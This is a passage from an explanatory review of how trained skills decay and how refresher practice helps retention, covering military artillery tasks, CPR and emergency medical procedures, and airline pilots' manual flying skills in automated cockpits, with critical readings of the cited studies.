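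The comparison at five months also understates how far the soldiers beat the prediction. The predictions in that row are for 16 weeks, but the soldiers took the test after about 22. For 22 weeks the formula gives an average of about 44%, so they beat the prediction by 16 points instead of 7. Their training between tests may explain this. It probably also explains why they did better at seven months than at two, since decay alone could not raise their scores. The formula may also overestimate decay, and these data cannot separate the two explanations.

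The paper calls the comparison a "true" test because the artillery tasks were not used to work out the original points. But the formula was chosen after several dozen had been tried on the artillery results. The question about time limits was also added because earlier predictions for timed artillery tasks had been too high. A stricter test would apply the finished method to a new occupation whose members did not practise between tests.

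Even so, the ranking is useful to a trainer deciding what to retrain first. Soldiers' aptitude scores were only weakly related to how much they retained. Their first attempts at a task, before the team's training, were a better guide. Tasks that more soldiers got right at first also had higher pass rates two months after training, with a correlation of 0.80. A trainer without the ten questions could therefore use the tasks trainees find hard on the first day as a guide to what to retrain first.

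### Practice beyond the first correct attempt

Overlearning is practice that continues after the learner can already perform the task correctly. According to earlier reviews summarised by Arthur and colleagues, the amount of overlearning is probably the most important influence on retention. Overlearning may strengthen the link between a situation and the right response, and make that response more automatic. It also gives people confidence, which reduces the anxiety that can impair their later performance.

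In 1982, Schendel and Hagman tested overlearning with soldiers who took apart and reassembled the M60 machine gun. The more the soldiers had overlearned the task, the less skill they lost. In 1992, Driskell, Willis and Copper pooled the experiments on overlearning and found a moderate overall benefit, which varied with the amount of extra practice, the kind of task and the length of the retention interval.

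The artillery experiment gives a rough idea of how long the benefit of a little extra practice lasts. Each soldier performed about half the tasks correctly once and the other half three times. Two months later, 96% of those who had reassembled the M60 three times could still do it, compared with 74% of those who had done it once. The soldiers with extra practice were also ahead on most of the 22 tasks, though often only slightly. By five months this general advantage had gone. At seven months the figures for the M60 were 91% and 86%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

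Extra practice had at most a weak effect on later performance. Rose and colleagues calculated 164 correlations between the two, and 16 were statistically significant at the usual threshold, when chance alone would produce about eight. They concluded that the hoped-for benefits "did not accrue", but added that longer or more intensive training might have worked better.

This does not contradict the machine-gun study or the meta-analysis, because two extra correct performances are very little overlearning. The soldiers also did them in the same week as the first, and later training on the job may have helped the others catch up. A few more repetitions at the end of a course seem to help for weeks, perhaps a couple of months, so someone who may wait two years for an emergency needs much more than that.

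The timing of the extra practice may matter as much as the amount. *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill* (Arthur, Day and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which 192 people trained for about 17 hours on a simulation of naval command and were tested after eight weeks without practice. People who had spread their practice out retained more than those who had done it in concentrated blocks. The experiment used a complex task because earlier research on decay had mostly used simple ones over short intervals. Most of the evidence on overlearning has the same limitation, so a trainer cannot assume that overlearning preserves the ability to make a difficult diagnosis as well as it preserves the ability to assemble a gun.

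### Why flying lasts longer than chest compressions

People often do chest compressions badly within months of a course, which is surprising if physical skills last better than mental ones. Pilots, by contrast, can usually still control an aircraft by hand after a long break. Four differences between the two skills might explain why manual flying is retained better.

One explanation is that a working pilot has spent hundreds or thousands of hours at the controls, while the office worker spent one afternoon on a manikin. The research on overlearning supports this in principle, but the artillery soldiers' two extra performances are far less practice than a pilot has had. The number of repetitions also cannot be the whole explanation, because at 110 compressions a minute, someone who practises for ten minutes performs the movement 1,100 times, far more often than any of the soldiers reassembled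 a machine gun.

It is also doubtful that flying skills last because flying is continuous. Chest compressions are continuous too, in the sense that the rescuer repeats the same movement with no natural end. Question 10 of the User's Decision Aid would score flying higher, because it gives 16 points for considerable motor skill, such as driving a car with a manual gearbox or tracking a moving target, and only 2 for pushing and lifting, which it counts as no motor skill. But only one of the original 54 tasks placed considerable physical demands on soldiers. The points also go up and down as the demands increase, as one would expect from an estimate based on few tasks.

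Feedback is a more promising explanation. A pilot who pulls back too far sees the nose rise and the airspeed fall, and can correct the mistake at once, so routine flying also teaches pilots how much to move the controls. A rescuer pressing on a chest cannot see how deep the compressions are, so repetition may only make a shallow push more habitual. The Army's evidence also supports this explanation. Soldiers did very badly at aligning the telescope, a task in which nothing showed them whether they had made a mistake. But that task is a sequence of steps with an arbitrary subtraction in the middle, so it is only indirect evidence about a continuous movement.

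The two skills may also face different standards. An examiner can fail a CPR candidate whose compressions are slightly too shallow, while a pilot who drifts a little off altitude is still flying the aircraft. If both groups lost half a standard deviation of skill after training, a pass rate of 98% among the pilots would fall to about 94%, while a pass rate of 70% in the CPR class, under a stricter standard, would fall to about 51%. The same loss of skill would raise the failure rate by 4 percentage points among the pilots and by 19 in the CPR class.

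In the collimator results, the same soldiers scored 95% when the examiner counted correct steps and 49% when the examiner counted flawless performances. Part of the apparent conflict between the flying and CPR findings is therefore probably due to different scoring. The stricter standard for CPR is still reasonable, because compressions that are too shallow move less blood.

The amount of practice and the strictness of the standard are thus the best-supported explanations, and feedback is a plausible one. To separate them, researchers could have two groups of beginners practise the same number of compressions, show only one group its compression depth on a screen, and retest both without the screen some months later. If the group that saw its depth kept more of its skill, feedback during training would explain at least part of the difference. The researchers would also need to report average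 depth and pace alongside the pass rate, because a strict pass mark can make a small loss look large.

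## Cardiopulmonary resuscitation and other medical emergencies

A rescuer giving CPR to an adult should press the breastbone down at least 5 cm, 100 to 120 times a minute, let the chest rise fully after each compression, and keep interruptions short. If the rescuer also gives breaths, each one should deliver enough air. Instructors often misjudge these things by eye, according to the American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025), the training section of its current guidelines. Researchers therefore use manikins with sensors that record each compression and breath.

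### How a manikin's recordings become a score

Researchers score these recordings in different ways. Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, rated CPR "excellent" only if at least 90% of compressions in a two-minute session were 50 to 60 mm deep, at the right rate and with full release of the chest.

Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, used a score from 0 to 100, with 75 as the pass mark. The score takes account of average depth and rate, along with release, hand placement and the number of compressions. Averages can hide errors. For example, a rescuer whose compressions alternated between 45 and 65 mm deep would average 55 mm, which is on target, although every compression was too shallow or too deep.

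In *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Competency Retention Among Registered Nurses* (2026), AL-Helih, Al-Ruzzieh and colleagues used a checklist that also covers the initial patient assessment and the use of an automated external defibrillator, which analyses the heart's rhythm and can deliver a shock. Anyone who missed even one required item failed.

Like certification tests, these tests reveal little about how well people recognise a cardiac arrest. The American Heart Association acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how to train the public to do this consistently.

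### What goes first, and how soon

AL-Helih and colleagues tested 265 nurses at one hospital straight after a course in basic life support, which covers CPR and the defibrillator. All passed the practical test. The team then retested each nurse once, after one, three or six months.

| Time since the course | Critical-care nurses who failed | General-ward nurses who failed | Average written score, critical care | Average written score, general wards |
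|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 83% | 74% | 86 | 88 |
| 3 months | 73% | 92% | 82 | 81 |
| 6 months | 83% | 91% | 83 | 79 |

Most of the decline in practical results occurred within a month. Written scores fell more slowly. The groups' averages were between 92 and 95 after the course, but both were below the pass mark of 84 by three months.

The practical failure rates probably exaggerate how much the nurses had forgotten, because one missed item was enough to fail, as in the Army's tests. The team also didn't check whether different examiners marked consistently with one another, and testing people minutes after practice inflates everyone's score.

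Across all three intervals, 79% of critical-care nurses failed, compared with 87% of general-ward nurses, a difference that chance could explain. The critical-care nurses did worse than the general-ward nurses at one month and better at three and six. They probably see more cardiac arrests, but the team didn't record how many arrests each nurse had attended, so the comparison can't show whether attending real arrests maintains the skill.

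Rescue breaths seem to be the weakest part of CPR. *Effects of monthly practice on nursing students' CPR psychomotor skill performance* (2011) describes an experiment with 606 nursing students, in which some practised for six minutes a month after their course and others did not practise. Those who did not practise gave breaths that were too small at every test over the following year. Their ability to compress the chest deeply enough dropped significantly between the ninth and twelfth months.

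Many students had probably never learned to give adequate breaths on the course, so their small breaths may not be a sign of skill decay. At three months, the students who practised gave breaths no larger than those of the others, and they could give adequate ones only by six months.

Oermann and colleagues saw the same imbalance in nursing students who all held valid certificates. On their first test, students in one group averaged 62 out of 100 for compressions and 18 for breaths. Nearly all the students placed their hands correctly and released the chest fully, but fewer than half of their compressions were at the right rate. Nobody had tested them at the end of their certification course, so the poor scores could again reflect poor initial learning, decay or both.

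People also get worse at the checks that accompany chest compressions. Anderson, Gaetz and Statz (2012), in *CPR Skill Retention of First Aid Attendants within the Workplace*, tested 244 paid workplace first responders on a scenario with an unconscious casualty. The longer ago they had trained, the worse they did at checking for safety before CPR, checking periodically for breathing, finding the right place on the chest and keeping the airway open.

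These studies suggest a rough order in which CPR skills fail, although they tested different people in different ways. Breaths are poor from the start, checks and compression rate are unreliable early on, and compression depth may hold up for some months. Results for hand placement are more mixed, since the nursing students did it well while the workplace responders got worse at it. The pattern partly fits the Army's finding that people drop steps that nothing prompts, because a casualty gives no signal to check the breathing again.

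### Evidence for a slower decline

Schoolchildren seem to lose less skill than the nurses did. In *Skill retention after school-based CPR training*, Onbasilar, von Groote and colleagues (2025) pooled 18 studies of pupils aged 6 to 18. In the randomised trials, 63% of pupils did compressions correctly straight after training and 60% did so two to four months later. In the trials with longer follow-up, the share fell from 78% to 75% after six to eight months. None of the declines was statistically significant, although the team describes a "notable decline" in its summary.

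The pupils may have lost some skill even though the change was not statistically significant. For compressions at six to eight months, the 95% confidence interval runs from a relative loss of 19% to a gain of 7%. Results also vary between studies. In one American trial, the share of pupils doing compressions correctly fell from 51% to 36% in about six months. In a German study without randomisation, the share who pressed to the right depth fell from 89% to 10.5% after eight months, while in a similar Spanish study it fell only from 63% to 56%.

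The pupils also had less skill to lose. In the trials that measured depth, their compressions averaged about 4 cm straight after training, a centimetre short of the adult standard. Researchers scored them on one component at a time, whereas the nurses had to get a whole checklist right. The pooled trials are decent evidence that children's compressions don't get much worse within a few months, but they can't rule out a moderate loss.

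Anderson, Gaetz and Statz studied first responders, some of whom had renewed their certificates at least once, and concluded that repetition may matter more than the number of days since the last course. If so, someone who has taken the course five times may do better after two years than a first-timer does after six months, as research on overlearning would predict. The team therefore doubts that changing how often people must recertify is the best remedy.

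However, the study did not randomly assign these workers to renew their certificates, so those who did may have been in the job longer or cared more about first aid. It is a good reason to record how many times people have trained, but it doesn't show that the interval is unimportant.

### Frequent practice or simply more practice?

Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues compared four training schedules over a year. At each session, participants did two minutes of CPR while a screen showed their performance and a coach corrected them. They repeated this until they reached the excellent standard or had made three attempts. The analysis included 167 people, or about 42 per schedule. The session counts in the table assume that everyone also trained at the start.

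| Schedule | Sessions before the final test | Time since last session | Excellent CPR at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | About 12 | 1 month | 58% |
| Every 3 months | About 4 | 3 months | 26% |
| Every 6 months | About 2 | 6 months | 21% |
| Every 12 months | 1 | 12 months | 15% |

Monthly training was clearly more effective than the other three schedules. The differences among those three are small enough to be due to chance, so the trial gives little support for moving from yearly to six-monthly sessions. Even with monthly training, 42% of people did not meet the standard.

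In the trial, the people who trained monthly had about twelve times as much practice as those who trained once, and had practised much more recently when they took the final test. This hardly matters to a hospital choosing a schedule, since monthly sessions bring both advantages. But the trial can't show that spreading out a fixed amount of practice would have the same effect.

Oermann and colleagues randomly assigned 475 nursing students to four sessions spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart, and 396 finished. Each session began with a test of 60 compressions and 12 breaths without feedback. The students then watched short videos, practised with on-screen feedback, rested for a few minutes and took the test again.

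All four groups of students improved, whether they trained daily, weekly, monthly or every three months. At the start of the fourth session, the daily group averaged 90 out of 100 for compressions, which was significantly higher than the three-monthly group but not significantly higher than the weekly or monthly groups. For breaths, the daily group averaged 88 and the three-monthly group 68.

These results do not show that daily training makes CPR skills last longer. The fourth test came one day after the previous session for the daily group and three months after it for the three-monthly group. The daily students may simply have had less time to forget, and Oermann and colleagues say that retention was not the focus of their study. To compare retention, they would have had to test everyone after the same delay, such as six months after the last session.

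The results suggest that when everyone had the same number of sessions, the gap between sessions had only a modest effect on compressions. Much of the monthly group's lead in the 2019 trial therefore probably came from extra and more recent practice. Oermann and colleagues propose that beginners master CPR in sessions close together, then practise at longer intervals to maintain the skill.

A trial described by the American Heart Association provides better evidence on spacing. Ambulance staff learned paediatric resuscitation either in four weekly sessions or on two consecutive days. Three months later, those who had trained weekly were better at ventilating an infant with a bag and mask and at inserting a needle into bone to give drugs, but they were no better at chest compressions.

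Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, reviewed 20 studies and concluded that spaced training generally improved retention compared with a single session. The review is weak support for that claim because it misdescribes the trial by Oermann and colleagues. It lists the trial as a comparison of spaced with massed training that found better retention at three months, but the trial had no single-session group and tested its groups after different delays.

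#### Advanced life support

Ambulance crews and hospital teams also use advanced life support, which adds drugs, airway devices and the interpretation of heart rhythms. In *Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training versus annual full-day training*, Moll, Riessen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 35 German ambulance staff to one of two programmes. One group had about two hours of initial training, then a 10- to 15-minute session every four weeks, and the other had a single full day of training.

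After a year, experts who didn't know which group they were watching rated videos of both groups handling a simulated cardiac arrest. The group with monthly sessions averaged 4.7 out of 5 and the other group 4.2, although both had started at similar levels. The gap was widest in leadership, teamwork and decision-making (4.8 against 3.9) and smaller in CPR (4.0 against 3.7). The monthly group also analysed the heart rhythm sooner, after 29 seconds instead of 45.

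More training time can't easily explain this result, because the short sessions and the introduction add up to only four or five hours. Familiarity with the test scenario could explain it. The monthly group had practised that scenario at every session, with only the order of the heart rhythms changing, while the other group had not seen it for a year. The wide gap in decision-making may partly reflect the monthly group having already made the same decisions a dozen times. The trial shows that brief monthly drills keep a team good at the scenario it drills, but not whether the team would also handle an unfamiliar emergency better.

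One group performed better, but the two groups felt equally confident at the end, so a manager could not have found the difference by asking them how ready they felt.

### Heart ultrasound and emergency airways

Some medical procedures are much rarer than CPR and harder to learn. One is transoesophageal echocardiography during a cardiac arrest, in which a doctor passes an ultrasound probe down the patient's gullet to see the heart. In *Low Frequency, High Complexity*, Ablordeppey, Terian and colleagues (2025) trained seven emergency physicians on a simulator every month for four months, until each could produce eight standard views without a mistake. The COVID-19 pandemic then stopped all practice for six months.

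When the team retested the physicians without warning, their average score had dropped 41%, from 32 points to 19. They could still obtain the three views that matter most in a cardiac arrest. They had forgotten mainly the names of the views and the probe settings.

The scoring may overstate the practical loss. Each view earned one point for the image and three for naming the view and describing two probe settings. A physician who produced all eight images but had forgotten everything else would have scored 8 out of 32, an apparent loss of 75%.

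The physicians also regained speed quickly, taking 7.3 minutes to find all eight views at their first attempt and 4.6 minutes at their second. That difference could matter a great deal during a cardiac arrest. The study had only seven volunteers and no comparison group, and the same instructor taught and examined them, so it is better evidence of which abilities fade than of how much they fade.

Evidence on emergency airway skills is more encouraging, at least for specialists. When doctors cannot place a breathing tube through the mouth or get air in with a mask, they may have to cut or puncture the front of the neck to reach the windpipe, a procedure called cricothyroidotomy. Boet and colleagues (2011) tested 38 fully qualified anaesthetists in a simulation of this emergency, taught them the procedure in one session and then tested them again. They retested some after six months and others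 after a year. Both groups still did better than before the training, and the longer wait made no significant difference.

Medical students fared much worse. In *Retention of emergency cricothyroidotomy skills*, 82 Danish students learned the procedure, and separate groups returned after one, three or six months. Scores had fallen by 6.7 points after one month, 8.2 after three and 9.9 after six, so about two thirds of the six-month loss occurred in the first month. Roughly a quarter of students passed at one month and at three months, and none passed at six.

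Experience is one likely reason for the difference, because anaesthetists manage airways every working day and constantly use much of the relevant knowledge. The studies also used different comparisons: Boet and colleagues compared the anaesthetists' later scores with their performance before the lesson, whereas the Danish researchers compared the students with their own best performance and with a pass mark. The anaesthetists could have lost part of what they gained and still been better than when they started, and the same may have been true of the students.

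Results for specialists also vary. The review *Training for pediatric cannot intubate cannot oxygenate* cites work in which anaesthetists kept the skill for 12 or 15 months, and another study that suggested decay after three months. It concludes that annual hands-on refreshers may be necessary. In a study summarised in *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, emergency doctors in training were slightly worse on their first attempt after a year than at their previous best, but needed fewer repetitions to surpass it.

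### What the guidelines recommend

Resuscitation courses usually last a few hours to a few days, with retraining every one or two years. For such courses, the American Heart Association recommends brief refreshers, called booster sessions, and gives this advice its strongest class of recommendation. The association also considers it reasonable to replace the single course with several sessions spread over weeks or months. Resuscitation Council UK's *Education Guidelines* likewise advise spaced learning to help people acquire and retain skills.

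The American recommendation doesn't name a single best interval. It is based on seven randomised trials with boosters one to six months apart, most of them with health professionals. In one study, attendance fell as boosters became more frequent. The association found no direct comparison of spaced and single-session courses in basic life support, and no study of boosters for adult advanced life support. The German trial, published the following year, provides limited early evidence on boosters for adult advanced life support.

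Someone can therefore hold a valid two-year card without any of the booster sessions the association recommends. An employer who wants to follow the evidence has to arrange these sessions separately. A few minutes on a manikin with a feedback screen every month or so would be the best-supported choice for the office worker, although most of the evidence comes from nurses and nursing students.

Strong evidence supports using feedback devices during CPR training. The American Heart Association cites 17 randomised trials in which the devices improved health professionals' compressions, and three with members of the public. But few researchers have measured CPR objectively some time after training with these devices, so it is unclear how much feedback on depth improves retention.

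Checklists and phone apps are less promising for bystanders. They improved some parts of simulated CPR, but in several trials they delayed the emergency call or the first compressions by 30 to 70 seconds. Both organisations advise bystanders not to use them during a resuscitation. Memory aids may therefore not make up for forgotten steps.

### Do better scores save lives?

No randomised trial has shown that refresher training for rescuers improves patient survival. None of the feedback-device studies that the American Heart Association reviewed measured patient survival or CPR performance in real emergencies. The most direct evidence for refreshers is an observational study of newborn resuscitation, in which staff performed better and infant mortality fell after a hospital programme introduced weekly sessions of three to five minutes. Other changes at the time could have contributed.

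Four further observational studies found that more patients survived cardiac arrest after hospitals introduced simulation training on the wards. The hospitals also made other changes, such as setting up dedicated resuscitation teams, and the association says the training's contribution cannot be separated from that of the other changes.

Moll and colleagues cite a study of 157 resuscitation attempts in four Danish hospitals, in which teams had shorter pauses in compressions if their leader had done simulation training within the past six months. The leader's years of experience in that role made no measurable difference. Studies of real cardiac arrests also link better compressions with survival. Refreshers therefore plausibly save lives, but leaders who seek out training may differ from those who don't, and patients who receive good CPR may differ in other ways from those who receive poor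 CPR.

A trial large enough to settle the matter would be difficult to run. Suppose 10% of patients survive and better training would raise this to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 7,700 cardiac arrests, split evenly between two groups. In the trial by Oermann and colleagues, only 16 of the 355 students with records gave CPR in a real arrest during the study. At that rate, and assuming one arrest per student, researchers would have to train about 170,000 people. Assigning whole hospitals or ambulance services to different refresher schedules would be more practical, because their staff attend far more arrests. Such a trial would need even more patients, however, to allow for differences between sites.

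## Automation and the loss of manual flying practice

An office worker certified in CPR may go years without using the skill. Airline pilots are in a cockpit most weeks, but they may still get little practice at flying manually. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots who had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. Only two said they at least sometimes switched off all automatic control and guidance to keep their skills sharp.

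### What each system takes over

| System | What it does | What the pilot has to do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flight director | Works out the control inputs needed to follow the chosen path and displays them as guidance | Scan the instruments and decide how to move the controls |
| Autopilot | Moves the flight controls | Move them by hand |
| Autothrottle | Adjusts engine thrust | Set the thrust levers by hand |
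| Flight management computer | Stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg | Tune radio beacons, work out the position and read the next step from a chart |
| Crew alerting system | Detects failures and recommends actions | Notice odd readings, compare instruments and diagnose the fault |

Manual flying means controlling the aircraft by hand with the autopilot off. "Raw data" flying is manual flying without the flight director. A pilot who hand-flies with the flight director on gets little practice in working out from the instruments how far to move the controls.

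A long-haul pilot who flies 600 hours a year in ten-hour flights makes 60 flights. If two pilots take turns landing, each lands 30 times. Ten minutes of hand flying on each of those 30 flights would add up to five hours a year, less than 1% of the pilot's time in the air.

Short-haul pilots land more often than long-haul pilots, but they may not fly by hand much more. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, studied 66 Boeing 737 pilots who had each flown, on average, 25 flights in the past month but only about three approaches by hand from around the start of the final approach.

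Pilots can often switch the automation off, but they have reasons not to. Many busy arrival and departure routes are designed for automated flight and are difficult to fly by hand in a large jet. Airlines also analyse recorded flight data, so a pilot who drifts off speed on a hand-flown approach may have to explain it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that pilots fear this, and that many airlines discourage or prohibit practising manual flying on ordinary flights. Some of the pilots Ebbatson interviewed called it a "catch 22": they risked straying outside limits if they flew by hand and losing the skill if they didn't.

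### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this problem comes from how engineers divide work between people and machines. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

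An operator who only monitors an automated system gets no practice in controlling it. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the judgement of when and how far to move a control. A formerly expert operator may therefore overcorrect and make the process swing around its target. It is then hard to tell whether a fault or the operator's overcorrection is causing the swings, and correcting them adds to the workload.

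The knowledge needed for diagnosis also becomes harder to retrieve if people seldom use it, and the operator lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over immediately from a failed system can't do that.

Taking over from the automation is also likely to be difficult, because something has usually gone wrong with the process and ordinary actions may not be enough. The operator therefore needs more skill than average and a lighter workload, but is likely to have neither. Operators also won't reliably notice developing problems, because experiments on vigilance have shown that even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

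Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She argued that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice from real failures.

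Her reasoning is plausible, but she had no measurements of how much skill people lose by supervising. Some people also find ways to keep practising. At one plant she knew of, the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. In a 1985 survey described by Ebbatson, 87% of pilots of the Boeing 767, one of the first highly automated airliners, said they tried to fly by hand as much as possible on every flight.

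### Four months without flying

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), in *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills*, trained two groups in an aircraft simulator, gave one group twice as much training as the other, and retested both after four months. The trainees forgot enough of the fixed procedures to matter in practice. Their control of the aircraft declined significantly on only some measures, and never by enough to matter operationally.

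Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, reviews an earlier report of what appears to be the same experiment. One group had five training trials and the other had ten. Emergency procedures were among the skills that declined most over the break. The group with ten trials still performed better afterwards. It needed more retraining trials than the other group to regain its own higher standard, but not more in proportion to its original training.

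Other studies in Gawron's review had similar results. In a 1972 experiment with a simulated spacecraft, participants performed procedures much worse after one month without practice, while their continuous control declined only moderately until three months had passed. In a 1973 study, naval pilots who hadn't flown for one or two years did only slightly worse at simulated carrier landings than pilots who were still flying. That study included only 15 pilots, so it could have missed a larger loss.

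Airline pilots keep flying, but they supervise automation that does part of their old job. A 1967 study of 176 military pilots is closer to their situation. Pilots who flew only to maintain their proficiency had more deficiencies than those with regular flying duties. They had the most trouble with tasks that required taking in information quickly while working the controls.

### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

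Casner and colleagues tested whether pilots who supervise automation keep the skills it replaces. Their 16 volunteers, seven captains and nine first officers, averaged 17,844 flying hours. They had spent about a quarter of that time in aircraft without a flight management computer, so they resembled the former manual operators in Bainbridge's argument. Each flew with a copilot who worked for the researchers, followed instructions and offered no advice.

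The pilots flew an arrival in three ways: with the autopilot, by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and by hand on raw data. They then used both kinds of hand flying for an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot climbs away instead of landing. The researchers counted an error if a pilot was more than 10 knots off the assigned speed, more than 300 feet off the assigned altitude, or so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale.

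On the arrival, pilots missed 5 of 144 assigned courses, speeds and altitudes with the autopilot and 29 of 288 by hand. The difference was not statistically significant. Over all three phases, they missed 53 of 672 assignments by hand, or about 8%. Casner and colleagues concluded that the control skills were mostly intact but somewhat rusty. They found no link between recent practice and control errors on the arrival or approach, but they could hardly have detected one, because only two pilots practised raw-data flying.

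The missed approach results are harder to interpret because the paper's text and table disagree. Pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one kind of hand flying and 2 of 32 in the other. The worse result is for flying with the flight director according to the text, but for raw-data flying according to the table. If the table is right, pilots' control became much less reliable when they had neither guidance nor spare time. If the text is right, the autothrottle may have confused them, as Casner and colleagues suspected it had on the arrival.

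#### Navigating without the computer

The pilots then flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach using radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. All had trained extensively in this kind of flying early in their careers, but none still practised it.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keep to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
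| Keep to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the missed approach point | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the missed approach heading | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot made no errors. As with the Army's artillery tasks, all-or-nothing scoring makes the result look worse. The pilots made 27 errors in 160 opportunities, or 17%. If those errors had been independent, about two pilots would have made none.

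The errors were still serious. Three pilots descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and four did not begin descending to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Nearly all remembered how to operate the radio equipment, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what they needed to do next, which the computer and its map display normally do for them.

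#### Recognising false readings

Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the warnings for instrument failures and introduced three faults. Other cockpit instruments still gave correct readings during the first two, but in the third every airspeed reading was false.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
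| Wrong heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| False airspeed | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 reached the stall warning |

An aircraft stalls when air stops flowing smoothly over its wings and they lose much of their lift. The 747's control column shakes to warn pilots before a stall. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had at most two warnings, and the rest had between four and 13. Most therefore worked out the fault eventually, but only after letting the aircraft get dangerously slow. The crew of Air France flight 447 also faced false airspeed readings.

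All five pilots who failed to check another altimeter left their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who checked. In an ordinary flight, the alerting system or a helpful copilot might have drawn attention to the fault sooner. These pilots had neither, so the results don't show how often a normal crew would make the same mistake.

Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings during their airline's recurrent training, but they did no better than the other nine on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, which would not prepare pilots for an unfamiliar one. A comparison this small could easily miss a real benefit, but it gives no reason to assume that existing practice is enough.

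### Mind wandering during supervision

Supervising the automation might preserve a pilot's navigation skills if the pilot follows each step. Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. The pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% when hand flying with the flight director, and 7% when flying on raw data.

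Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings when the airspeed readings were false (0.76). Mind-wandering had no significant link with errors in controlling the aircraft. The researchers suggest that pilots who habitually think about other things while the automation flies lose more of their ability to navigate and diagnose faults.

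With only 16 pilots, these correlations are imprecise. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.83 for navigation and from 0.42 to 0.91 for stall warnings. That calculation assumes roughly normal scores, and a pilot with 13 warnings could strongly influence the result.

The explanation is uncertain too. A tired or bored pilot might daydream and make mistakes on the same day without having lost any skill. The researchers recorded pilots' thoughts only in the simulator, so they couldn't tell whether the same pilots had been inattentive over years of airline flying.

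The study also had no control group of similar pilots who had kept flying without automation, and no scores from the end of the volunteers' training. It therefore can't establish how much skill the volunteers had lost. Three of the 16 said they had never had much training in puzzling instrument readings, so some of their difficulty may be due to poor initial learning.

### Recent practice and career experience

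Ebbatson's 66 pilots came from one airline and had between 500 and 17,900 hours of commercial flying experience. In a simulator, each flew a raw-data approach with one engine shut down, a crosswind and no autothrottle, followed by a missed approach. An examiner rated 22% of the pilots as tolerable but notably weak, although all had just passed their licence check.

Total flying hours did not predict any aspect of performance, but pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the past month held a steadier airspeed on the simulated approach. After controlling for total hours, the correlation between recent manual approaches and variation in airspeed was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about 19% of the differences between pilots on this measure. Hours in older, less automated aircraft were related to how pilots moved the controls, but not to how accurately they flew.

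The evidence that recent practice is more closely linked to performance than long-term experience is weaker than Ebbatson's counts suggest. He reports 12 significant correlations for recent practice and six for long-term manual flying, out of 74 performance measures. However, he seems to have used a one-sided test for recent practice and a stricter, two-sided test for long-term experience. Both analyses included 46 pilots, but a correlation of about −0.38 has a p-value (a measure of how easily chance could produce the result) of 0.005 for recent practice and 0.010 for long-term experience. On the stricter test, only five of the 12 correlations remain significant, and chance alone would produce about four. The link between recent practice and airspeed is strong enough to remain convincing.

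It still doesn't prove that recent practice caused the better flying, because pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often.

Comparing fleets reduces this problem, because the schedule largely determines how often a pilot lands. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The airline selected nearly all the pilots at random, so the study did not rely on confident volunteers. The captains averaged 15,020 flying hours, against 3,374 for the first officers, but had made an average of only 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, against 16.6.

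On a raw-data approach, seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits for a licence test. With such small numbers, the gap could be due to chance, but the captains' typical deviation from the approach path was also more than twice the first officers'. The captains were 20 years older on average, flew a much heavier aircraft and had done less manual flying in their latest simulator sessions, so the study couldn't isolate the effect of their landing less often.

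In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets, which let them separate the effects of rank and fleet. Fleet was the strongest predictor of performance, and long-haul pilots flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school. This is the best of these studies for judging the effect of practice, although long-haul and short-haul pilots may also differ in other ways.

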